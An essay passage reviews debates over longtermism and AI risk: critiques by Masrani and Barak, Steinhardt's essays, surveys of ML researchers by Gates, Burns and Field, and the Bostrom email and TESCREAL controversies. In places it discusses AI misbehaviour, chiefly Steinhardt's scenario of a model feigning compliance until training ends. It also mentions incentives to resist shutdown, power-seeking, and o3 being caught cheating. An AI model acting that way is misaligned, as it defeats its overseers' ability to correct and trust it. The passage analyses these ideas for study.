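The problem also extends to ordinary choices. If someone ordering a pizza thinks there is any chance of having to play the Pasadena game afterwards, the pizza has no expected value either. Masrani concluded that people should treat probability as a tool to use where it works, and drop the idea that a rational person must have a probability for everything. He allowed that longtermists could assume a measure over futures, as statisticians do, but said they must defend it with data or a physical theory.

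Daniel and Cotton-Barratt were right that an infinite set of possible futures does not by itself make expected values undefined. But Masrani's conclusion that the expected value of the future is undefined may still be true for another reason. Wilkinson, in *The unexpected value of the future*, argues that the evidence supports a probability distribution over the value of the future that behaves like the Pasadena game. Extreme outcomes are so large, compared with how quickly they become unlikely, that the sum never settles on a single value. A similar pattern appears in Greaves and MacAskill's figures, where the largest scenario given any probability tends to outweigh the rest. For example, a 0.01 per cent chance of settling the Milky Way adds at least 10³² lives to the expected total, a hundred million times their main estimate. Wilkinson thinks that ordinary expected value theory, combined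 with an impartial count of everyone's welfare, gives absurd results in such a case. He agrees with Masrani about the problem, but proposes an extension of the theory that would rescue longtermism.

Masrani's complaint about data does not depend on this mathematics. He objected that the draft compared a malaria figure based on field measurements with an AI safety figure based on guesses, as if the two were equally reliable. Cotton-Barratt pointed out that estimates for malaria charities also contain personal judgements. But he agreed that nobody should make decisions by literally calculating the expected number of future lives saved, and said that anyone who used Shivani's reasoning in earnest would rightly face a lot of criticism.

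Masrani also feared that the philosophers' standing would make people trust a bad calculation. When Oxford professors use equations to look a billion years ahead, he asked, which of their readers "would feel comfortable saying otherwise?" Such deference would be the opposite of the prejudice against outsiders that Bostrom is supposed to have met.

### Barak's demand for measurement

In *Why I am not a longtermist* (2022), Boaz Barak, a theoretical computer scientist at Harvard, avoided the question of infinite sets and objected to the precision of Bostrom's billionths. He compared them to a measurement reported to three significant digits from an instrument accurate to one. He thought that forecasts decades ahead could at best get a probability right to within a factor of ten. He wrote that even in an average of 1,000 experts' answers, what one expert ate for breakfast probably shifts the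 result by more than 0.001 per cent.

The breakfast example is well chosen because one expert who says 6 per cent instead of 5 moves the average of 1,000 answers by 0.001 percentage points, the entire effect that Greaves and MacAskill expect from $1 billion. No survey could therefore detect whether the money had worked.

But one can sometimes estimate a small change without knowing the total precisely. A driver who knows what share of deaths seat belts prevent can be confident that wearing one helps, even with only a vague idea of the risk of crashing. Asteroids are a more awkward example for Barak, who lists monitoring them among the essential things a society should do. Greaves and MacAskill put the remaining chance that an asteroid at least ten kilometres wide will hit Earth in the next hundred years at 1 in 150 million. That is far smaller than any figure they use for AI, but it comes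 from astronomical records. Barak seems to object mainly to probabilities without evidence, whatever their size. Narayanan and Kapoor later made much the same objection to forecasts of AI risk in general.

Barak next argued that people can't improve what they can't measure. Nobody can observe a probability falling, so people who work on a distant risk don't know whether they are succeeding. They need a measurable proxy that is connected to the risk, such as the number of nuclear warheads for the risk of nuclear war. The proxy doesn't have to be exact. He noted that machine learning had made great progress with artificial benchmarks and with training objectives that only roughly matched the task.

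This was good advice, and much AI safety research had already begun to follow it, with experiments like those *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had suggested. But a proxy can also mislead. If Bostrom was right about the treacherous turn, a machine could do well on every benchmark and still be dangerous.

Barak also argued that societies solve long-term problems only through a series of short-term improvements. Neanderthals probably died out because modern humans had better tools and organisation, and whatever might have saved them would also have improved their lives at the time. Countries can reduce the danger of nuclear war by dismantling one warhead at a time. In theory, they could also give up modern science, but he was certain they never would. He is persuasive that societies usually solve long-term problems through gradual improvements, but less persuasive that they must. A government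 can stop a particular project without abandoning science, and OpenAI and Anthropic both paused or delayed some training in 2026.

### A ten per cent risk is not a tiny probability

Barak explicitly exempted AI risks that are likely within a decade from his criticism. He said he might disagree with the calculations of people who expect a catastrophe soon, but he fully agreed with the need to act on near-term risks. If someone made a convincing case that humanity faced a real chance of destruction in the near future, he wrote, most people would want to prevent it without needing to hear about trillions of descendants.

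One can check this by counting only the 8 billion or so people alive now, assuming that a catastrophe would kill them all, and keeping Greaves and MacAskill's guess that $1 billion averts 1 per cent of catastrophes. At $4,000 a life, spending $1 billion on bed nets saves 250,000 people.

| Chance of catastrophe | Expected lives saved by $1 billion of AI safety work | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
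| 0.1% | 80,000 | $12,500 |
| 0.3% | 240,000 | about $4,200 |
| 1% | 800,000 | $1,250 |
| 10% | 8 million | $125 |

If the chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.1 per cent, as Greaves and MacAskill assumed, spending on AI safety does less good than spending on bed nets unless future people count. The two do equal good at slightly over 0.3 per cent. At Toby Ord's estimate of one in ten, AI safety does 32 times as much good as bed nets, even without considering future people, space travel or digital minds. The weak point is still the guess about what the money achieves. If $1 billion averted only 0.01 per cent of catastrophes, bed nets would do more good even at a risk of 10 per cent.

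The objection to tiny probabilities applies to anyone who would put AI safety first however small the risk was, but not to someone who believes the risk is 10 per cent within decades. To change that person's mind, a critic would have to show that the estimate is wrong or that the proposed remedies won't work. Greaves and Tarsney, in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, likewise present the standard case as starting from risks that are already worryingly high.

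David Thorstad has argued against longtermists that a high risk of extinction also makes the astronomical numbers harder to believe. Suppose the risk is 10 per cent in every century. If humanity survives this century, it can expect to last about nine more, or 90 billion lives at ten billion per century. Counting these future people makes preventing extinction about twelve times as valuable as counting only people alive today, rather than trillions of times. To reach the larger figures, longtermists must assume that the risk will soon become very low and stay low. Ord does expect humanity to reach safety if it survives the present period, but that claim needs its own evidence.

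Since many longtermists believe the near-term risk is high, appealing to trillions of future lives adds little to their practical case and can put people off. A commenter on Barak's LessWrong repost of the essay compared the argument to a sales pitch, in which a buyer will listen to a car dealer who promises to save them $1,000 but will walk away from one who promises infinite utility.

Barak ended his essay by saying the subject needed to move from philosophy books and blogs to experiments. He later joined OpenAI to work on AI safety and co-wrote "Deliberative Alignment" (2024), which describes how the company trained models to reason about written safety rules before answering. The researchers tested the models on harmful and harmless requests and counted the mistakes.

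## Testing which arguments machine learning researchers find convincing

In January 2022 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in a series of essays called "More Is Different for AI" that ML researchers underrated thought experiments, including Bostrom's paperclip machine. His advice to his colleagues was nearly the opposite of Barak's.

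Steinhardt described two ways of thinking about the risks of future ML systems. People who take what he called the Engineering approach start from existing systems and work on failures that already do serious harm, or on minor ones that they expect to get worse. People who take the Philosophy approach start from very advanced systems that nobody has built and ask what such systems would do, even when they don't know the details. "Philosophy" is his name for a method that both philosophers and computer scientists can use.

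The two camps sometimes reach the same conclusion for different reasons. Both think giving a system the wrong objective is dangerous. Engineers think so because of what Facebook's recommendation system has done, and the Philosophy camp because of arguments like those in *Superintelligence*. Both also worry about systems that fail in unfamiliar situations. But the Philosophy camp expects more data to fix most self-driving car failures, and worries more about situations where people can't supply the right answers even in principle.

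According to Steinhardt, committed engineers tend to find the Philosophy approach confused and ungrounded, while its supporters think most engineering work does little for long-term safety. His impression after a decade in the field was that the median ML researcher had about zero sympathy for Philosophy. In a reply to a comment on one of the essays, he guessed that the field's default was 95 per cent empirical evidence and 5 per cent philosophy. He recommended closer to half and half, and put himself at 70 to 30.

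### Sudden changes in machine learning

The series takes its title from a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson, who argued that more of the same thing can produce something different in kind. For example, uranium sustains a chain reaction only when enough of it is in one place. In *Future ML systems will be qualitatively different* (2022), Steinhardt listed four such changes in machine learning.

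| When | What increased | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| About 1995 | Computer storage | Learning from data became the main approach to AI |
| About 2015 | Computing power and data | Deep neural networks overtook simpler methods that beat them on small problems |
| 2020 | Size of language models | Models could do a new task after seeing a few examples of it |
| 2021 | Length of training | Networks that had only memorised their examples suddenly learned the underlying rule |

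Storage mattered because learning needs data. Warren Weaver proposed using statistics to translate languages in 1949, but IBM published its first model of this kind only in 1988. The model learned from 2.87 million sentences of parliamentary debate, at a time when a gigabyte of storage cost thousands of dollars.

The 2021 change, which researchers call grokking, is the strangest of the four. After 1,000 steps of training on artificial mathematics problems, a network got every training example right and almost every new problem wrong. At around 100,000 steps its score on new problems suddenly rose, and by a million steps it was nearly perfect. A researcher who stopped the experiment at 50,000 steps would probably have concluded that the network could not learn the rule.

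Steinhardt used these examples to argue against the Engineering approach, in which people forecast by extending trends. He argued that breaks in trends are themselves a trend, and on his list the gaps between breaks had shrunk from twenty years to five to one. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because he chose the examples himself and recent changes come to mind more easily. He acknowledged both problems and offered to bet that more such changes would follow.

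A commenter objected that all of Steinhardt's evidence came from experiments and none of it showed that the Philosophy approach predicts better. Steinhardt replied that he was not claiming it did, and that each method had its own strengths. His examples show that extending trends is unreliable, but not that thought experiments are any more reliable. He did not name a thought experiment that had predicted any of the four changes.

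### Steinhardt's case for thought experiments

In *Thought experiments provide a third anchor* (2022), Steinhardt gave a more modest reason to use thought experiments. Forecasters who compare future AI with current ML systems miss abilities that have yet to appear, and those who compare it with people tend to expect human motives. Steinhardt suggested also comparing it with a perfect optimiser, a machine that always finds the best means to its goal, such as Bostrom's paperclip machine. Real neural networks are not perfect optimisers, but this comparison errs in different ways from the other two, so it can reveal problems they miss.

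Steinhardt also described where thought experiments had failed. Early ones imagined a single AI far more powerful than any other technology of its time, whereas he expected many systems of varying ability. Later ones gave machines neatly defined goals, and he doubted that anything inside a real network would match them. He thought such experiments were good for identifying large problems but poor at providing the details engineers need to solve them.

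His main example, in *ML systems will have weird failure modes* (2022), applies Bostrom's treacherous turn to the training process. Suppose a system in training can plan far ahead and already has an aim that differs from what its trainers reward. If it acts on that aim now, training will change it, so it does what the trainers want until training ends.

Steinhardt thought this "pretty crazy and implausible" when he first heard it. He realised he objected mainly because the ML systems he knew could not plan far ahead or understand their own training, and his four examples had taught him not to rely on such limits. He still had other doubts. A system that really shared its trainers' aims would score just as well in training, so the score doesn't determine which kind of system they get. A system might also learn what its trainers want well before it can make long-term plans. He also wrote that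 detailed stories about the future are almost always wrong. He concluded that something like the story might happen, though many of the details would probably differ, and that researchers should study what goes on inside networks as well as their outputs.

Steinhardt compared AI development to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi built in Chicago from layers of uranium. With 56 layers, the pile would do nothing. With 57, according to Steinhardt, it would have consumed itself within two hours and killed everyone nearby if nobody had controlled it. Fermi knew the threshold from theory and measurement, and he had cadmium rods to slow the reaction, so he ran the pile at half a watt for several minutes and shut it down. AI researchers have no comparable theory, instruments or means of control. Steinhardt believed they could develop them by combining thought experiments with real ones.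 His largest disagreement with the Philosophy camp was that he expected experiments on current systems to reveal a good deal about future ones.

### Gates and Burns test eight readings

Later in 2022, Vael Gates, a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, and Collin Burns showed Steinhardt's essays and seven other introductions to AI safety to ML researchers. They chose the researchers at random from those who had published at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the field's leading conferences. *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (Gates and Burns, 2022) reports that about 28 people rated each item from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. A score of 4 for liking or agreement was neutral.

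| Overall rank | Author | Subject | Author's background | Place in reading order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jacob Steinhardt | The introduction and first three essays of his series | ML professor | 3 |
| 2 | Vael Gates | A talk on what AI researchers think about AI risk | Not an AI researcher | 7 |
| 3 | Sam Bowman | Why language researchers should engage with AI safety | ML researcher | 2 |
| 4 | John Schulman | Common arguments about alignment | ML researcher | 8 |
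| 5 | Stuart Russell | "Of Myths and Moonshine" | AI professor | 1 |
| 6 | Paul Christiano | Current research on alignment | ML researcher | 6 |
| 7 | Ajeya Cotra | Why alignment could be hard with deep learning | Analyst at a foundation | 5 |
| 8 | Joe Carlsmith | Existential risk from power-seeking AI | Philosopher | 4 |

Carlsmith's talk came closest to the argument of *Superintelligence*. He argues that people may well build machines that can make plans and understand what power would let them do, and that companies and governments will have strong reasons to use them. If it is hard to give such machines the right aims, some may seek power that nobody meant them to have, and people could permanently lose control of the future. Carlsmith estimated the probability of this, but a comment on *Existential risk from AI survey results* points out that his estimate covers only one kind of AI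 catastrophe and only the years before 2070.

Researchers rated Steinhardt's essay highest for liking, informativeness and agreement. Carlsmith's was rated lowest for liking and informativeness, but roughly level with Cotra's for agreement. Researchers found Cotra's essay about as informative as Russell's and Schulman's, but agreed with it less than with those two.

The differences near the top are small. Steinhardt's average score for liking was 5.7 and Gates's was 5.4, each with a standard error of 0.2. A commenter calculated that if the true averages were equal, a gap this large would appear by chance about 29 per cent of the time. The commenter treated the scores as coming from different people, but the same researchers rated both items, so comparing each researcher's two scores might be a more sensitive test. By the commenter's method, two averages with these standard errors would have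 to differ by almost 0.6 for the gap to be unlikely to arise by chance.

Gates and Burns list several recurring complaints from the researchers' written comments, which were blunter than the scores. The researchers wanted to hear from AI researchers, and they wanted realistic material with empirical evidence instead of speculation. They disliked philosophical approaches and a focus on existential risk or fear. A philosopher's talk about existential risk was open to all these complaints, since they concern the author, the method and the subject.

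### Why the philosopher came last

The researchers could see who had written each item, so Carlsmith's profession may have lowered his score. But profession explains the rest of the ranking poorly. Gates, who was not an AI researcher, came second, while Christiano, an ML researcher, came sixth. Cotra was not writing as a philosopher, but her essay did nearly as badly as Carlsmith's talk. If standing in the field had decided the order, Russell should have done better than fifth, though his essay was eight years old by then and did not consider modern language models.

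Several commenters thought the subject was a better explanation, because Carlsmith and Cotra were the most direct about catastrophe. One suspected that researchers liked arguments for AI safety as long as they left out the main concern. But Gates's talk does not fit this explanation. *Risks from Advanced AI (June 2022)* (Gates, 2022) describes a talk whose first 23 minutes cover recent progress, researchers' forecasts and the case for existential risk. The rest reports what other AI researchers had said about that case, including their objections. Perhaps the audience was willing to hear about extinction because Gates had first listened to researchers' doubts.

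Gates's score has its own problem, since participants had exchanged emails with Gates and were waiting for payment from Gates. Gates thought this made little difference because they seemed willing to criticise the material in their written answers.

Everyone also went through the material in the same order, and the whole set was supposed to take three and a half hours. The three lowest-ranked items came in a row, right after Steinhardt's essays, which participants liked best. Tiredness alone can't explain this, because the items by Gates and Schulman came later and ranked higher. Carlsmith may have ranked lower by comparison with Steinhardt. Participants had also just read an essay by Steinhardt that called one approach "Philosophy" and said that most of their colleagues had no sympathy for it, so some of those who then complained about philosophical approaches may have taken the word from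 him.

Steinhardt's first place is harder to explain if researchers simply disliked philosophical content. The essays participants read included his defence of thought experiments, the paperclip machine and the system that behaves well only until training ends. He barely discussed human extinction in them, which must have helped. But he had been less mild in Stanford CRFM's *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models* (2021), where he predicted a "weird and, unfortunately, risk-laden future" and called deceptive machines a logical conclusion of current trends. In the 2022 essays he used examples ML researchers knew, and admitted that he had found the argument crazy himself. Researchers may have trusted him because he was one of them, or because he wrote as they would have. The study can't separate these explanations.

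One reader proposed testing the influence of authors' names by giving people the same texts with the names swapped. If half the participants read Carlsmith's argument under an ML professor's name and half under his own, any reliable difference in their ratings would be a messenger effect. Judging by the pilot's standard errors, individual scores typically differed from the average by about 1.1 points. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of half a point, researchers would need about 73 people for each version, or nearly 150 in all. Gates agreed that status mattered but doubted that they had the time, money or access to participants for such a test.

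Researchers can also like an essay without being persuaded by it, and Gates and Burns did not ask whether any item had changed anyone's mind. One commenter pointed out that an article that didn't discuss AI risk could have won. Another objected that Gates and Burns seemed to assume the arguments were right and only the presentation needed work. That objection is fair. When people who know a technology well reject an argument about it, the argument may be weak, and they may like another version better only because it leaves out the part they rejected.

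Gates and Burns recommended more short technical introductions and more lists of problems that ML researchers could start on immediately. Hendrycks, Carlini, Schulman and Steinhardt had already published one such list, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021). It presented four kinds of work as ready for research: making systems robust, monitoring them for hazards, steering what they do and reducing the dangers of using them.

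Putting the arguments in technical terms did not always convince researchers. Richard Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann restated the case for catastrophic risk in deep learning terms in "The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective". Reviewers at one venue liked it, but the chair rejected it as "too speculative". ICLR later accepted it for its 2024 conference.

### Interviews with 97 researchers

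Gates had also interviewed 97 AI researchers individually in February and March 2022, before ChatGPT came out. Gates chose 92 of them from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML and five on recommendation. Gates presented them with two arguments. The first was that highly intelligent systems would fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this would be dangerous. The second, a form of instrumental convergence, was that such systems would have an incentive to avoid being shut down or limited.

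Opinion was divided on both arguments. People who rejected the one about designers' intentions often said that researchers would solve the problem in the normal course of work, that testing would catch failures before release, or that people are not perfectly aligned with each other either. Those who rejected the one about shutdown mostly expected designers to choose objectives that did not create the incentive, or expected people or other AI systems to monitor the systems. LeCun had answered Russell similarly in 2019. None of these objections depends on who made the argument.

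Researchers who accepted either of Gates's arguments were very likely to expect advanced AI, but many who expected it still did not accept that it would be dangerous. Three-quarters said at some point that it would arrive eventually, though many of them thought it would take more than fifty years, and 22 per cent said it never would. Of 30 people who at some point said that advanced AI would never come, nine also gave a date for it in the same conversation, which suggests that some of them had not thought much about the question before.

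Five or six months later, 51 per cent said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15 per cent said they had done something new at work because of it. These results are striking for one conversation with someone from outside the field, but people were reporting their own beliefs to a project that hoped to influence them, and there was no comparison group. A lasting effect also need not mean greater concern. Still, far fewer would have reported any effect if ML researchers automatically dismissed outsiders who raised existential risk.

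Gates asked 55 people whether they would consider research on alignment, usually leaving out those who had rejected the arguments. Only 13 were potentially interested, and nearly all of them said they would need to learn more first, or would need a specific research question or some incentive. Among those who were not interested, some said it was not their problem to solve, and others wanted to see examples of the danger in current systems.

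### Field's survey

During a fellowship in Cambridge, Severin Field studied the reasons for such disagreements. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field 2025) reports his survey of 111 people. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors, and about one in ten replied. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16 per cent worked in industry, and 9 per cent were AI safety researchers, most of them from Field's own fellowship programme.

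The survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Share who agreed | Average, safety researchers | Average, academics | Average, industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
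| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AI | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| People generally overstate catastrophic risks | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |

The shares in the table overlap. Since 77 per cent thought researchers should be concerned and 43 per cent thought people overstated the risks, at least 20 per cent must have agreed with both statements. The two views are consistent, because someone can think that a danger deserves attention and that the best-known people warning about it exaggerate it.

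Field found that the answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think it would have no goals of its own, people could switch it off, and others overstated the risks. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected it to develop drives of its own and wanted researchers to worry about catastrophe. Field compared this division to the one Steinhardt drew between Engineering and Philosophy. Field also noted that the most worried respondents knew slightly less about standard ML concepts than the others.

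On average, safety researchers and academics disagreed most about the off switch. Safety researchers were far more sceptical about it, but only slightly more likely to expect drives for self-preservation. The dispute may therefore be more about whether people could stop a machine that resisted them than about whether a machine would ever resist.

Field also asked how familiar respondents were with certain terms, and 63 per cent had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. The survey's abstract gives 21 per cent as the share who had heard of it, but the detailed results show that this is the share who knew at least a fair amount about it. By comparison, 47 per cent knew at least a fair amount about the alignment problem. The unfamiliarity is partly due to ordinary specialisation, since 41 per cent had never heard of Markov random fields, a standard tool for modelling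 probabilities, or knew only the name. People can also accept the idea without knowing the term, since half of the respondents expected AI to develop drives for self-preservation.

Respondents who knew AI safety terms were more worried. Of those who knew at least a fair amount about scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise systems that are hard to check, 15 per cent agreed that people can always turn AI off, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. Field suggests that many sceptics are unfamiliar with the research and do not fundamentally disagree with it. The data fit that explanation, but they would also fit if people who were already worried read more about the subject. The ten or so safety researchers, who know the vocabulary and hold the strongest views, may explain part of the pattern. Even with them included, the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and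 rejecting the claim that people overstate the risks was only 0.23, so one accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in the other.

Field gave each respondent one of four short texts at random to test whether reading it changed their opinions. None of the texts was by a philosopher. They were Russell's "Of Myths and Moonshine", a warning about future technology by the computer scientist Bill Joy, a forecast of rapid progress by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and a magazine article that did not mention AGI or existential risk. Random assignment avoids the fixed-order problem in Gates and Burns's study. Respondents rated Russell's text the most convincing, but none of the four changed opinions by a statistically significant amount. Only 87 respondents reached this part of the study, about 22 for each text, so Field could have missed a modest effect.

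Respondents still made familiar complaints. One compared forecasting AI from improvements in computing to the work of the futurist Ray Kurzweil. Another objected to predicting the future by extending a graph, the habit Steinhardt had criticised in engineers. A third found "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

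## Researchers who reject the philosophers' values

Most of the objections so far depend on evidence. Timnit Gebru and Dan Hendrycks object to the future they think the philosophers want, a disagreement about values that no experiment would settle. They agree on little else. Gebru, a computer scientist who studies bias in AI, regards talk of extinction as a distraction from harm to living people, while Hendrycks, an ML researcher who directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, warns that AI could cause extinction.

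### Bostrom's 1996 email

In January 2023 Bostrom heard that somebody was searching the archive of the Extropians mailing list, a transhumanist forum where he had posted as a student. He decided to publish his worst message before anyone else could. In that email, from about 1996, he had written that a sentence calling Black people less intelligent than white people was true. He had then used a racial slur to show how he thought most people would hear the sentence.

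In *Apology for an Old Email*, Bostrom called the message disgusting, said it did not represent his views "then or now", and apologised for the slur. He attributed some differences in cognitive ability to unequal access to education, nutrition and health care, and left it to others to debate whether genes also contribute to differences between groups. The Daily Beast's *Top Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Admits Writing 'Disgusting' N-Word Mass Email* noted that he had not explicitly apologised for the claim about intelligence. It was unclear from the apology whether he now thought that claim false.

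Oxford opened an investigation and condemned the views in the email "in the strongest terms possible". It reached its finding on 10 August 2023. According to the extract that Bostrom added to his apology, the university told him, "we do not consider you to be a racist," and accepted the apology as sincere.

Gebru gave the fullest response of any AI researcher. In a Mastodon thread, she reproduced the email and called the apology even worse. She was angriest with her own field for citing Bostrom after the email became public, as the Future of Life Institute did in its 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development and Yoshua Bengio did in an essay on "rogue AI". She told AI researchers to stop promoting people whose ideologies threatened "actual living humans right now".

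Gebru also wrote that Bostrom had spent his entire career warning about "dysgenic pressures", the idea that less intelligent people might have more children and lower the intelligence of the species. That is an exaggeration, since most of his work concerns other subjects, but he did include the idea in an early paper on existential risks. VICE's *Prominent AI Philosopher and 'Father' of Longtermism Sent Very Racist Email* quotes his remark that "we might evolve into a less brainy but more fertile species". He added that the trend might not hold or that genetic engineering might reverse it, and that evolution was too slow for the matter to become urgent.

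The email seems to have confirmed opinions more than it changed them. Gebru had disliked effective altruism for over a decade. The hostility between researchers who work on present harms and those who work on catastrophic risks also predated the disclosure. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) recalls a November 2022 talk in which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, then on leave at OpenAI, said that the two communities "despise each other". On the other side, Bengio and the letter's organisers kept citing Bostrom.

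Surveys show no clear effect either. Between 2022 and 2023 the median ML author's estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome did not change, though the share who put it at 10 per cent or more fell by ten points as the survey expanded to more venues. Alexander (2026) reports in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that over half of the 1,580 respondents to Katja Grace's 2024 survey gave human extinction or similar disempowerment at least a 10 per cent chance, slightly more than the year before. None of these surveys asked about Bostrom, and ChatGPT came out six weeks before the apology, so a small effect would be undetectable.

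Effective altruists expressed the most public worry about the email. One wrote in *Nick Bostrom's "Apology for an Old Email"*, a forum thread, that they and others feared for their professional reputations if they stayed associated with the movement. Some ML researchers may have drawn the same conclusion and cited someone other than Bostrom, which an opinion survey would not detect. By September 2025, Al-Sibai was calling the affair "a minor controversy" in *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning*.

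### Gebru and Torres on the roots of the AGI race

In April 2024, Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, published "The TESCREAL Bundle" in the journal First Monday. They asked why so many people treat artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an obvious goal. AGI is a loosely defined term for AI that can do most of what people can do.

TESCREAL stands for seven overlapping movements.

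| Movement | Main idea |
|---|---|
| Transhumanism | Use technology to enhance human beings radically |
| Extropianism | The first organised version of modern transhumanism, from around 1990 |
| Singularitarianism | Expect a sudden transformation, usually through an intelligence explosion |
| Cosmism | Settle space and re-engineer the universe |
| Rationalism | Train people to reason better, partly to bring such a future about |
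| Effective altruism | Use evidence and calculation to do the most good |
| Longtermism | Give priority to the far future |

In *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a public discussion transcribed in Truthdig, Torres said the acronym began as a way to save space. Bostrom alone had links to nearly every movement on the list, and a draft that spelled out such links for each person became unmanageable.

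The historical claim depends on a link between eugenics and transhumanism. Torres distinguishes two waves of eugenics. In the first, governments and campaigners tried to change a population over generations by influencing who had children. The second began in the 1970s, when genetic engineering made it seem possible to alter individuals directly. Torres says that first-wave eugenicists developed transhumanism by asking why anyone should stop at perfecting the species when they could replace it with a better one. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, did serve as president of Britain's Eugenics Society.

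Gebru found the link to AGI in the work of Ben Goertzel, who had reviewed *Superintelligence*. Goertzel, whom Torres credits with naming AGI in a 2007 book, also wrote a Cosmist manifesto. Gebru concluded that he wanted AGI in order to create beings that would no longer be human. Unlike Bostrom, Goertzel is optimistic about such machines, but Torres thinks this difference matters little. Torres argues that accelerationists, who want to build AGI quickly, and "doomers", who expect it to kill everyone, mostly share a vision of digital minds spreading through space, and that they differ over how likely disaster is on the way.

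DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, argues in its summary *The TESCREAL Bundle* that discriminatory attitudes from the eugenics movement remain widespread among people trying to build AGI. It says these attitudes result in systems that harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, while the people building them use the language of safety to avoid accountability.

### Testing a system with no defined purpose

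Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument that doesn't depend on the history. Engineers can test a system built for a particular purpose, but "undefined systems like 'AGI' cannot be appropriately tested for safety" (abstract, reprinted by the Center for Genetics and Society). AGI has no agreed definition. Globaïa's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* quotes OpenAI's charter, which describes systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". That definition doesn't specify what the system should do with any particular input.

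A little statistics shows why scope matters. If a system fails with probability *p* each time, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

Setting this to 5 per cent gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. If a bank tries a speech recogniser on 3,000 of its customers' calls and finds no serious error, it can be fairly confident that the rate of serious errors is below one in a thousand. But this holds only if the bank chose the calls at random from those the system will handle. No such sample exists for a system meant to do any task for anyone, and 3,000 successes are little evidence of how well it will do the next kind of task.

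One reply is that engineers can still test a general system for specific dangers, as METR did when it caught OpenAI's o3 cheating. Such tests are good at finding faults, but they can't establish that no others exist, and Gebru and Torres were making only the second point. A company could also test a general model separately for each use, as the bank did. That helps if the company controls how people use the model, but most companies that sell chatbots don't.

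Bostrom also distrusted tests, because a deceptive machine could pass them and turn on people later, which he called the treacherous turn. Gebru and Torres's argument applies even if the machine is not deceptive, because a system with no agreed purpose has no agreed standard to pass. Bostrom concluded that people should solve the control problem first. Jaiswal (2025) reports in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary of the paper, that Gebru and Torres instead want developers to build well-defined, well-scoped systems. A researcher who finds eugenics irrelevant could accept that advice, but following it would mean giving up general-purpose chatbots, which would be a big loss because so many people find them useful.

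### Whether the origin of an idea matters

One objection to the historical argument is that an idea's origin does not decide whether it is true. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also introduced correlation, and the eugenicists Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher built much of modern statistics. ML researchers use their methods every day, and the methods are equally accurate regardless of who invented them. The same goes for the claim that a machine with a badly chosen goal might resist correction. Alan Turing worried about losing control to machines decades before anyone wrote about longtermism, and Stuart Russell's off-switch calculation does not rely on any assumption about improving the human species.

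Gebru and Torres can reasonably answer that AGI is an aim, whereas correlation is a tool. The motives of the people who chose an aim help explain why a field pursues it. The history is therefore relevant to why people want AGI, but not to whether AGI would be dangerous.

Even as an explanation, the history is incomplete. A company whose managers had never heard of transhumanism would still want a machine that could do most paid work. Torres's evidence about present attitudes consists largely of shocking statements by prominent people, such as approving citations of Charles Murray, who has written about race and intelligence. Those statements are evidence about the people who made them, but they can't show how common such attitudes are among the thousands of engineers who work on AI. In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, a reply from outside ML, Brennan asked whether the label is informative at all.

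*Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) offered a more conciliatory reply to early versions of the criticism. It borrowed philosophy's distinction between a concept, such as justice, and people's different conceptions of it. It argued that the ideas under the TESCREAL label belong to one conception of AI safety, which takes a particular view of AGI's place in history, and that someone can reject that conception and still want AI to be safe. Treating the whole subject as morally impure, it said, makes it harder to develop a better version and leaves people no way to redeem work that others have criticised.

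The paper has influenced other researchers. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) cites it, and in *Whose Safety?* (2026), Silva and Serena Oduro tried to measure whose harms AI safety research covers. They used language models to classify the abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences. Safety papers grew from 0.5 per cent of the total in 2020 (about 35 papers) to 6.4 per cent in 2025 (nearly 1,300), overtaking papers on AI ethics. Of 2,182 safety papers, only 8 mentioned race.

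That last figure is partly a product of the method. Each paper could belong to only one class, and the definition of ethics included discrimination while that of safety did not, so a paper about racial bias would normally count as ethics. Only 3 of the 254 papers that focused on race described racial harm in the vocabulary of safety, which is better evidence. Silva also points out that most AI companies' safety frameworks set thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control but none for discrimination. NVIDIA and Cohere are exceptions. Choosing which harms get thresholds is a value judgment, and Gebru's criticism applies to that choice whether or not it has anything to do with eugenics.

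### Hendrycks on replacing humanity

Hendrycks thinks researchers should take extinction more seriously, but he is suspicious of some who say they do. In *Suicidal Compassion*, a September 2026 essay in AI Frontiers, he argued that utilitarian thinking at AI companies could lead people to accept the replacement of humanity.

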